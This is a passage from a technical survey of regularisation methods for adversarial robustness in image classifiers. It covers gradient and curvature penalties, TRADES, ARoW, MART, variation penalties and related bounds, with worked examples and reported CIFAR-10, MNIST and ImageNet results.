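Wu and Li trained five-layer ReLU networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and tested them on all 10,000 test images against 20-step PGD, with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 or an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.03. Their reported accuracies let us calculate how much of the improvement came from each part of the total gap, measured here in percentage points of accuracy.

| Attack | Strength $\lambda\epsilon$ | Jacobian norm | Clean minus robust training accuracy | Robust training minus robust test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
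|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 1280 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 69.2% |
| Euclidean | 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 86.7% |
| Euclidean | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 87.6% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 2289 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 70.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.001 | 138.9 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.005 | 76.7 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 88.7% |

Most of the improvement came from reducing the attack increase. Measured by accuracy, even the weaker penalty eliminated the attack increase, and robust test accuracy rose by about 17 points. The robust generalization gap barely changed. Under the Euclidean attack it grew slightly at first, because the penalty raised robust training accuracy from 81.8% to 100%. Clean test accuracy also rose, from 89.5% to 93.6% and 92.8% at the strongest settings.

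The penalties that worked were much weaker than the derivation suggests. With $\lambda = 1$, the strength $\lambda\epsilon$ would be 0.5 for the Euclidean attack and 0.03 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack, five or six times the largest values in the table. With a smaller $\lambda$, the penalised loss may not exceed even the first-order estimate, but it stayed above the loss under PGD throughout training in the run that Wu and Li plotted. This is evidence that it can track the robust loss on an easy dataset at small radii. The $\ell_\infty$ radius was a tenth of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, and Wu and Li did not compare the penalty with adversarial training.

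### Curvature and local linearity

A curvature penalty addresses the failure of the first-order estimate by also penalising the leading term of the remainder. For an attack of size $\epsilon$ in direction $z$, this term is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2 z^\top (\nabla_x^2\ell)\,z$. In the linear example it is 0.005 at radius 0.1, which raises the estimate from 0.163 to 0.167, very close to the true 0.168. At radius 1 it adds 0.472 and gives 0.957, still well below the true 1.313.

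The matrix of second derivatives is too large to compute for an image, since a 3,072-value input has more than nine million of them. Comparing two gradients avoids this, because

$$\nabla_x\ell(x + hz) - \nabla_x\ell(x) \;\approx\; h\,(\nabla_x^2\ell)\,z$$

for a small step $h$. The squared norm of the left-hand side can then be the penalty, with $z$ chosen along the gradient or its sign, where an attacker would start. The step size matters for networks with kinks. In the one-input example with the kink at 0.05, a step of 0.01 finds two zero gradients and no curvature, while a step of 0.1 crosses the kink and detects the change.

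A local-linearity penalty looks at the whole budget. It searches for the change at which the straight-line prediction is worst:

$$E(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left|\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - \nabla_x\ell(x) \cdot \delta\right|.$$

The robust loss on an example is then at most $\ell(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_* + E(x)$, with no approximation. In the linear example at radius 1, these terms are 0.127, 0.358 and 0.829, and they sum to the exact robust loss up to rounding. For the kinked score, $E$ is 2.452, which is the entire rise in loss that the Jacobian penalty did not capture.

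Both penalties reduce the computational advantage over adversarial training. The curvature penalty needs a second input gradient, and training has to differentiate through both gradients. The local-linearity penalty brings back an inner maximisation, usually by PGD, and its gradient term still needs double backpropagation. The method can be worthwhile only if a short search is enough. It may be, because a loss that is nearly linear within the budget has no peaks for a short search to miss. But the bound holds only for the true maximum. If PGD stops short of it, the penalty is too small, and the model may look more linear than it is.

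### Gradient penalties under strong attacks

Small gradients can indicate gradient masking rather than robustness, so results for gradient penalties are convincing only if they hold under strong attacks. Finlay and Oberman reported that their penalty was competitive with adversarial training and checked this result with gradient-free attacks, but their work predates AutoAttack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the unsquared $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, computed by double backpropagation on clean images only. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, a Swin transformer reached 51.58% robust accuracy with the penalty and 56.12% with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. Its clean accuracy was 77.78% with the penalty and 77.20% with adversarial training. The same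 network trained normally had a clean accuracy of 84.19% and a robust accuracy of zero.

The difference between the two methods was smaller at lower radii, 1.18 points at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255, though adversarial training might have done better there if it had used those radii in training. The difference grew at larger radii, as expected of a first-order method, but stayed below 10 points against 100-step PGD at every radius up to 32/255.

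| Network | Activation function | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | Smooth | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50 | GeLU (smooth) | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| ResNet-50 | SiLU (smooth) | 30.58% | 33.40% |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |

The ResNet-50 figures come from a controlled comparison in which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a trained network with smooth functions and kept the training recipe the same. With ReLUs, the gradient penalty failed, and clean accuracy fell to 16.94%. The activation function made little difference to adversarial training. They attribute the penalty's failure to the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient at each kink, which mean that gradient descent on a gradient penalty is not guaranteed to work. They suggest that this is why earlier gradient penalties did poorly on large datasets. Finlay and Oberman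 did use ReLU networks, but their finite step can cross a kink that an exact gradient does not reflect, which may have helped. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

The main experiment weighted the penalty by 1.2 and the clean loss by 0.8, so the penalty counted for 1.5 times its first-order value. Changing the weights to 1.4 and 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. A weight above the first-order value is reasonable if the estimate is too low, as it was in the linear example.

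By their count, each batch takes two passes through the network in ordinary training, five with the gradient penalty, and eight in adversarial training with three PGD steps. The measured times were nearly proportional, at 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds. Compared with adversarial training, the penalty reduced training time by 37% and robust accuracy by 4.5 points.

The gradient's direction matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised only the direction, rewarding gradients that were strongest along the edges in the image. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 35.02%, although the objective did not directly limit the gradient's norm.

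### The exact penalty for two classes

For two classes and the 0-or-1 loss, there is a penalty that equals the attack increase exactly, at any radius. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a classifier by the region $A$ of inputs that it labels 1. Under attack, the classifier fails on an input if it was already wrong, or if it was right but the input is within $\epsilon$ of the other region. The robust error is therefore

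$$\text{clean error} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A),$$

where $\epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A)$ is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but less than $\epsilon$ from the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues call $\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter, because it measures the boundary by the data in a strip around it.

Suppose class 0 has five training points, at −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.03, and class 1 has five, at 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With a radius of 0.1 and a threshold at 0, the clean error is zero, but two points lie within that radius of the threshold, so the robust error is 0.2. Moving the threshold to 0.17 misclassifies the point at 0.05 and leaves no point within the radius. The clean error rises to 0.1, the perimeter term becomes zero and the robust error falls to 0.1.

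The perimeter extends to classifiers that output a number $u(x)$ between 0 and 1. For $n$ training examples, the adversarial total variation $\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon$ is defined by

$$\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(u) = \frac1n\left[\sum_{y_i = 0}\Big(\max_{B(x_i)} u - u(x_i)\Big) + \sum_{y_i = 1}\Big(u(x_i) - \min_{B(x_i)} u\Big)\right],$$

where $B(x_i)$ contains the inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. It adds up how far the attacker can raise the output on class 0 and lower it on class 1. If $u$ is smooth and $\epsilon$ is small, each bracket is approximately $\epsilon\|\nabla_x u(x_i)\|_*$, so the gradient penalty is the small-radius version of this exact expression.

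Bungert and colleagues prove that minimising the average of $|u(x) - y|$ plus $\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(u)$ is an exact convex relaxation of adversarial training. The two problems have the same minimum, and thresholding a solution of the relaxation gives an optimal binary classifier. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that this perimeter approaches an ordinary boundary length, weighted by the density of the data, as the radius $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. Under certain conditions, adversarial training then selects a classifier with the shortest weighted boundary among those with the lowest clean error.

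The exact formula still gives no information about the robust generalization gap. Li and Li constructed a memorising classifier with no training points near its boundary, so its perimeter term on the training data is zero, yet it fails under attack on new data.

The total variation is hard to minimise because it contains maxima. If the attacker has several equally good moves, the usual gradient formula from Danskin's theorem no longer applies. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, rewrite the maxima to deal with this. The highest value of $u$ near $x$ equals the highest average of $u$ over any probability distribution on the nearby points, since the distribution can put all its weight on the point where $u$ is highest. An attack then becomes a rule, which they call a random walk, that spreads each input over the points within $\epsilon$ of it. For a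 fixed rule, the rise in loss is linear in $u$, and the total variation is the maximum of this rise over all rules.

Suppose the only possible inputs are $a$ and $b$, less than $\epsilon$ apart, with half the data at $a$ in class 0 and half at $b$ in class 1. Let $u(a) = 0.2$ and $u(b) = 0.7$. The best rule swaps the two inputs, and

$$\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(u) = \tfrac12(0.7 - 0.2) + \tfrac12(0.7 - 0.2) = u(b) - u(a) = 0.5.$$

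The coefficients, $-1$ at $a$ and $+1$ at $b$, show how the penalty responds to a small change in each output. If $u(a) = u(b)$, swapping the inputs and leaving them alone are equally good, and each rule gives its own set of coefficients. These sets, called subgradients, replace the gradient where it does not exist. For continuous functions, Bungert and Schmitt show that some rule always attains the maximum and that every subgradient comes from such a rule. For the larger class of bounded functions, where the solutions of the relaxed problem naturally lie, usually no rule attains the maximum, and Bungert and Schmitt can describe subgradients only as limits.

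In image denoising, a similar rewriting of ordinary total variation led to algorithms that alternately update the image and the dual variable. Bungert and Schmitt suggest that adversarial training could use the same approach, alternately updating the classifier and the random walk. However, the problem is convex only in the function $u$. A neural network's output is not a convex function of its weights, so training one would still not be guaranteed to find the minimum.

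## Penalties on changes in the model's predictions

Gradient and Jacobian penalties estimate an attack's effect from slopes at each training input. The alternative is to run the attack and penalise how far it moves the model's predictions. This takes about as much computation as adversarial training, but it doesn't rely on the loss being nearly linear within the perturbation budget. The best-known penalty of this kind is TRADES, and many later ones modify it or borrow from it.

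### From boundary error to TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start with a two-class classifier that computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign, with labels $y = \pm 1$. Its robust error splits in the same way as for the nonlocal perimeter:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error},$$

where natural error is the error rate on clean inputs and boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until the attacker changes them.

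The two terms can conflict. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true label switches every $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 1 because every input is within $\epsilon$ of a switch. A classifier that always answers $+1$ has natural and robust errors of 1/2 each.

Both errors are counts and have no useful gradient, so they are replaced with a smoother loss $\phi$ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative. Two examples are the hinge loss, $\max(1 - a, 0)$, and the base-2 logistic loss, $\log_2(1 + e^{-a})$. Deriving the bound then takes three steps.

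1. A known result for losses of this type says that the natural error exceeds the lowest achievable natural error by at most $\psi^{-1}(R_\phi - R_\phi^*)$. Here $R_\phi$ is the expected value of $\phi(y f(x))$, $R_\phi^*$ is its lowest possible value, and $\psi$ is an increasing function that depends on $\phi$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(t) = t$.
2. The boundary error counts inputs that the classifier gets right and the attacker can flip. Dropping the condition that the classifier is right can only raise the count.
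3. A flip means that $f(x)f(x') \le 0$ for some permitted $x'$. Dividing by a positive number $\lambda$ does not change the sign, so $\phi$ is at least 1 there.

Together these give

$$\text{robust error} - \text{lowest natural error} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}(R_\phi - R_\phi^*) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right).$$

The last term does not contain the label, because of the second step.

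Zhang and colleagues proved that no better bound of this form holds for every distribution. They also measured how loose the bound is on real data by training a network on a very easy task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

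The training objective departs from the theorem in several ways. It leaves out $\psi^{-1}$, allows more than two classes, and moves $1/\lambda$ from inside $\phi$ to the front of the penalty, where it acts as a penalty weight $w$. In the form that later papers use, TRADES minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[-\ln p(y_i \mid x_i) + w\max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_i')\big)\right].$$

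The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when two predictions agree and positive otherwise.

The KL divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions does not bound the boundary error. If an attack moves a prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class flips and the error on that example goes from 0 to 1, but the divergence is 0.0008 nats. The cross-entropy between the two predictions is at least 1 bit for any flip between two classes. The KL divergence is this cross-entropy minus the entropy of the clean prediction, and the subtraction removes that guarantee.

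### The training step and the original results

For each batch, TRADES first attacks the inputs with PGD, increasing the divergence from the clean prediction instead of the loss on the correct label. The attack starts from the clean input plus a little random noise, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean input and its gradient there is zero. After the attack, which takes ten steps on CIFAR-10, TRADES updates the weights with a gradient step on the clean cross-entropy plus the weighted divergence.

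Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the same increase in weight raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

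Their main CIFAR-10 result used a larger network and a weight of 6. Its robust accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%. An entry based on the method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because plain adversarial training with early stopping matches the published TRADES figure, as the experiments on robust overfitting showed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) later compared the two methods using the same architecture and averaging the weights over training. Under AutoAttack, TRADES reached 54.31% and plain adversarial training reached 53.98%.

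### What a weight of 6 does

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack. The divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226.$$

The clean cross-entropy is 0.105, so with a weight of 6 the TRADES objective is $0.105 + 6 \times 0.226 = 1.463$. Plain adversarial training would minimise the robust cross-entropy, which is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$.

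The attack raised the cross-entropy by 0.405, and the TRADES penalty for the change in the prediction was 1.358. The penalty therefore exceeded the increase in loss by 0.952. A penalty weight of about 1.8 would have made the two equal. Every number here comes from one training image, so the difference does not estimate the loss on new data.

A heavy penalty on changes in prediction favours cautious predictions. Suppose a second model gives the correct class 0.7 on the clean image and the same 0.6 under attack. Its clean loss is 0.357, more than three times as high, and its robust cross-entropy is still 0.511. But the divergence is only 0.022, so the TRADES objective falls from 1.463 to 0.486. The objective therefore strongly favours the second model, although it is no better under attack and worse on the clean image. This is one way that clean accuracy can fall as the weight rises.

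Even with a weight of 6, the TRADES objective can be lower than the robust cross-entropy. For small changes in the predictions, the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the loss grows in proportion to it. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the loss rises by 0.011 but the weighted divergence is only 0.003. At any fixed weight, some changes are small enough that the penalty is less than the rise in loss.

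The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a change does harm. If the second class had been the correct one, the same attack would have raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and reduced the loss from 2.303 to 0.916. The TRADES penalty would still be 1.358, which would discourage the model from changing a wrong answer.

### Treating examples differently

Yang and colleagues correct this by putting the label back into the bound. Let $z(x)$ be a permitted input at which the predicted class differs from the prediction at $x$, if there is one. Their theorem says that the robust error is at most the natural error plus the probability that both of these hold:

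- the predicted class at $z(x)$ differs from the one at $x$;
- the correct class has a probability below 1/2 at $z(x)$.

When the attacker changes a correct prediction, the model predicts a wrong class at $z(x)$, so the correct class has less than half the probability there (ignoring ties). The second condition excludes flips from a wrong answer to a right one, so with two classes the bound equals the robust error. With more classes, the bound can exceed the robust error because an input that moves from one wrong class to another counts twice.

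For training, Yang and colleagues replace the flip with the KL divergence and the second condition with $2(1 - p(y \mid x'))$, which is at least 1 whenever the condition holds. They call the resulting method ARoW, for anti-robust weighted regularization. Its penalty on each example is

$$2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\,\big(1 - p(y \mid x')\big),$$

and it adds this to a clean cross-entropy with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the other classes. They acknowledge that the KL divergence is not an upper bound on the 0-or-1 error, so the objective loses the theorem's guarantee, as it does in TRADES.

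MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training, 2020) uses a similar penalty but multiplies the divergence by $1 - p(y \mid x)$, so the weight depends on the clean prediction. Its main loss also differs, combining cross-entropy on the attacked input with a term that penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The table gives the three penalties for a two-class model, with the constant in front of the divergence set to 6 in each.

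| Probability of the correct class, clean → attacked | TRADES | MART | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.358 | 0.136 | 0.543 |
| 0.9 → 0.2 | 6.874 | 0.687 | 5.499 |
| 0.1 → 0.4 | 1.358 | 1.222 | 0.815 |

MART's penalty gives almost no weight to the image in the middle row, although its main loss does cover that image. The model classifies the image confidently, but the attacker can easily change the prediction. ARoW keeps most of the penalty on this image. The case in the last row can arise when the attack maximises the divergence, as in TRADES, but not when a successful attack maximises the loss on the correct label.

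Yang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs of each.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

MART is more accurate than TRADES under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 56.30% against AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but 51.87% against the attack whose loss ignores the scale of the model's scores, and Yang and colleagues conclude that MART masks gradients. The difference between attacks is larger for GAIR-AT, which gives more weight in the robust loss to examples near the decision boundary. Its accuracy was 67.27% under PGD and 46.41% under AutoAttack. Any scheme that reweights examples by their response to one attack is worth testing against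 a different one.

ARoW's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.84 points higher than that of TRADES, but part of this lead comes from label smoothing, which the TRADES run did not use. When both used it, the lead was 0.49 points, and ARoW's clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher, which is the clearer gain.

ARoW's advantage over TRADES was larger on the least robust images than on the most robust, as the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues grouped test images by the probability that an adversarially trained network assigned to the correct class under attack. In the least robust group, ARoW classified 357 attacked images correctly and TRADES 317. In the most robust group, the figures were 3,529 and 3,524.

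*Robust Alignment* reports an experiment that complicates the idea that fragile examples deserve more emphasis in training. The experiment weakened or removed the perturbations only on training images whose predictions an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual radius. Robustness hardly changed, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images did serious damage. These findings are compatible with the original idea if extra emphasis helps most on images of middling difficulty. Yang and colleagues' comparison of ARoW with MART under AutoAttack fits this reading, since ARoW classified 136 more images correctly than MART in the second least robust group and 2 fewer in the least robust.

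*Robust Alignment* combines its reduced perturbations with a consistency penalty. The method randomly alters one image in two ways, attacks both versions, and blends the results. The penalty encourages the model's prediction on the blend to match the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions. These blended images lie between attacked images, at points TRADES never uses, but they still derive from the training set.

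### From a known attack to a stronger one

A model may meet attacks stronger than those it trained against. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the set of changes used in training the source $S$ and the larger set available to the attacker the target $T$. Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the expected losses under each, and $\hat L_S$ for the training loss under the source. Then

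$$L_T - \hat L_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat L_S).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the stronger attack on new data, and the second is sampling error. If the source allows no change, $\hat L_S$ is the clean training loss and the left-hand side is the total gap, with the expected robust loss in place of the validation average. The total gap is then divided at the clean loss on new data instead of at the robust training loss. The invented model had a clean validation loss of 0.45, so its total gap of 1.40 divides into $1.50 - 0.45 = 1.05$ from the attack and $0.45 - 0.10 = 0.35$ from sampling error.

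The bound on the first bracket uses a quantity called variation. Suppose the model computes features $h(x)$ and then applies a classifier to them. The variation over a set of changes $N$ is

$$\mathcal V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)}\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2.$$

The worst input in the source and the worst in the target both lie in $T(x)$, so their features differ by at most the maximum over $T(x)$. If the classifier's output changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the output, then

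$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\sigma\,\mathcal V(h, T).$$

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier linear example, with weights $(1, -2)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the score varies by up to $2 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ between two permitted inputs. With $\rho = \sigma = 1$, the bound is 0.6, but the attack raised the loss by only 0.041.

A learner who doesn't know the target can't compute the variation over it, so Dai and colleagues penalise variation over the source and assume there is an expansion function $s$ with $\mathcal V(h, T) \le s(\mathcal V(h, S))$ and $s(0) = 0$. For a linear score and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, variation is proportional to the radius, so a target with twice the source's radius gives $s(v) = 2v$. They prove that a linear expansion function exists for a class of linear feature extractors. For deep networks they have only measurements, in which a straight line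 with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation of 315 saved models.

Clean training is a permitted source in the theorem, because a set of changes only has to include the original input. But it is useless as a source for the penalty, because with only one permitted input the source variation is zero for every model, while the target variation can be large. Dai and colleagues prove that no expansion function exists in this case unless the features are restricted, for instance to constants. If the attacker's budget is known, one can instead penalise the variation over that budget directly. The argument above also holds on each training example, so the clean training loss plus $\rho\sigma$ times the measured variation is an upper bound on the robust training loss, though this does not address the sampling error.

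The paper's method adds source variation as a penalty in adversarial training and estimates it with a version of PGD that perturbs two inputs at once. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Test condition | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 (source) | 47.47% | 48.84% |
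| $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| Source or $\ell_2$, radius 1 | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| Source or spatial distortion | 4.38% | 18.62% |

The penalty helps most against attacks that training did not include, although not against the $\ell_2$ attack here. It lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points. At the source budget, where this reference measures the gap, the improvement was 1.4 points. With a larger network, the improvement was 0.1 points and clean accuracy fell by 13 points.

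### A quadratic upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, wanted a loss that would make adversarial training with cheap, one-step attacks more effective. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's scores, and its matrix of second derivatives with respect to them has a spectral norm of at most 1/2. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the scores under attack, $p$ for the clean prediction, and $e_y$ for the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Taylor's theorem then gives

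$$\ell(x + \delta) \;\le\; \ell(x) + (p - e_y)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

The middle term is the first-order rise in the loss, and it is negative if the change helps the correct class. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, the bound uses the actual change in the scores, so it holds even if the network has kinks.

In the running example, let the scores be $\pm 1.099$ on the clean image and $\pm 0.203$ under attack, so the probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.6. The terms are 0.105, 0.179 and 0.401, which add up to 0.686. This sum is above the robust cross-entropy of 0.511, as it must be, and much closer to it than the TRADES objective of 1.463 is.

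The inequality covers only the perturbation found during training. If a one-step attack misses a more harmful perturbation, the bound can be lower than the true robust loss. You and Lee reported a similar problem with FGSM-RS, a one-step method with a random start. Adding the bound lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%, which they attribute to poor attacks during training.

The bound helped with most other methods. You and Lee tested two schedules with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The static schedule used the bound throughout. The decreasing schedule began with the bound and shifted linearly to the ordinary adversarial loss, because the bound can overemphasise robustness late in training.

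| Training attack | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | Ordinary | 81.53% | 48.33% |
| 10-step PGD | Static bound | 80.24% | 49.91% |
| 10-step PGD | Decreasing bound | 82.78% | 49.02% |
| N-FGSM (one step, strong noise) | Ordinary | 81.21% | 45.17% |
| N-FGSM | Static bound | 80.76% | 47.00% |
| N-FGSM | Decreasing bound | 80.77% | 46.60% |

TRADES scored 50.16% under AutoAttack in the same experiments, slightly above the best figure in the table, but took 3.50 hours to train. PGD with the static bound took 2.64 hours, and N-FGSM with the same bound took 0.70 hours.

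### LOAT and RegMix

*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* proposes logit-oriented adversarial training (LOAT). LOAT targets the gap in clean loss between adversarially and normally trained models, not the robust generalization gap. It acts on how the model spreads probability among the wrong classes of a clean image. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.7 and the two wrong classes have 0.2 and 0.1, the variance of the wrong-class probabilities is 0.0025, and it falls to zero if both have 0.15.

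Let $P_C$ be the average of this variance over the images that the model classifies correctly, and $P_M$ the average over the rest. LOAT adds a multiple of $P_C - P_M$ to the loss early in training, nothing in the middle, and a multiple of $P_M - P_C$ at the end. For a ResNet-18 trained for 110 epochs, the early phase is the first epoch and the late phase starts at epoch 100. The reversal is based on experiments with simple networks, which used a related measure of how far the correct class's score is from the others. Models with a larger gap had higher values of this measure after 10 epochs of training, but lower values after 1,000.

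The link between that measure and the penalty is weak. The derivation replaces scores with probabilities, then replaces the resulting expressions with lower bounds or approximations. Minimising a lower bound on a quantity does not ensure that the quantity is small, so the penalty is best judged by its results. One variant, LORE, also penalises the squared difference between the probabilities for clean and attacked images. It applies this extra penalty to misclassified images in the early phase and to correctly classified ones in the late phase.

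The results are mixed. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18, the basic version raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 44.94% to 46.50%. Adding LORE to TRADES raised accuracy against the one-step attack from 57.89% to 62.47% but lowered it against 20-step PGD from 52.00% to 50.43%, which is a reason to suspect gradient masking. With a million generated training images, LORE raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 86.17% to 88.46% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 54.65% to 53.87%. Other combinations gained up to one percentage point under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy improved more consistently than robustness, as expected from the gap that LOAT targets.

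*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) compares predictions at the start and end of a fast attack. Earlier methods penalised the squared distance between the two, which treats them alike. The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. It is 0.226 from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) and 0.311 in the other direction. RegMix uses both directions, with a larger weight on the term that treats the starting prediction as the target. A third term pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one. The weights are 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10 and 1,200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100, so they need to be tuned again for each dataset.

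On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the full method raised accuracy over its baseline, FGSM-PGK, from 56.08% to 57.46% against 10-step PGD, but only from 49.51% to 49.86% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 80.08%. On CIFAR-100, the method gained 0.56 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy. Liu and Ojha don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, and the AutoAttack gains are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

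RegMix's most interesting result is for a larger network on CIFAR-10. The baseline's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.36% at its best checkpoint to 40.25% at the end of training, while RegMix finished at its best value, 53.04%. The baseline's clean accuracy also fell by 15 points, which is not typical of robust overfitting. This suggests that the baseline's training was unstable, rather than that RegMix reduced robust overfitting.

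### The part of the gap these penalties reach

Most of these penalties directly control the attack increase, which is one part of the total gap. They differ in whether the whole objective is at least as high as the cross-entropy under the attack used in training.

| Penalty | What it acts on | Objective at least the attacked cross-entropy? |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Attack increase | No, at any fixed weight |
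| ARoW | Attack increase, mostly on vulnerable examples | No |
| MART | Attack increase, mostly on examples with low clean confidence | Yes, because it contains that loss |
| Source variation | Extra loss from attacks beyond the source | Yes, for the source attack, because it contains that loss |
| Quadratic bound | Attack increase | Yes, by the inequality |
| LOAT | Spread of clean predictions; LORE also acts on the attack increase | Depends on the method it joins |
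| RegMix | Changes in prediction during and after the attack | Yes, because it adds to that loss |

None of these penalties bounds the robust generalization gap. If Li and Li's memorising classifier gives near-certain answers, its predictions barely change under attack on the training data, yet it fails under attack on new data. Zhang and colleagues prove their bound for expected losses and leave the finite-sample analysis to future work. Dai and colleagues separate out the sampling error and cite other research for bounds on it.

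The penalties can still narrow the gap indirectly, by steering training towards models that happen to generalise better. TRADES can also narrow it more directly, because its divergence needs no label. Averaging the divergence over unlabelled images as well brings the average closer to its expected value. Yang and colleagues trained with ARoW on 500,000 extra images and reached 60.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, using a smaller network than the one that had reached 55.15% without them. That difference is several times the gain from replacing TRADES with ARoW, but it can't all be attributed to the penalty, because ARoW's clean loss also used the extra images.

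## Penalties on sensitivity to the weights

Penalties on input gradients and on changes in prediction act mainly on the attack increase. Another family of penalties starts from a bound on the robust generalization gap. If small random changes to the trained weights hardly raise the robust training loss, the weights need only be specified roughly, and a rough specification can carry less information about individual training examples than a precise one. PAC-Bayesian theory expresses this idea as an inequality, and most of the penalties below come from trying to minimise its right-hand side.

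### PAC-Bayesian bounds

A PAC-Bayesian bound uses two probability distributions over a network's weights. One must fix the prior $P$ before looking at the training data. The posterior $Q$ can depend on the data in any way and is usually centred on the trained weights. Despite its name, it need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound applies to the average robust loss of networks drawn at random from $Q$, and it grows with the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$, here taken over weights instead of classes.

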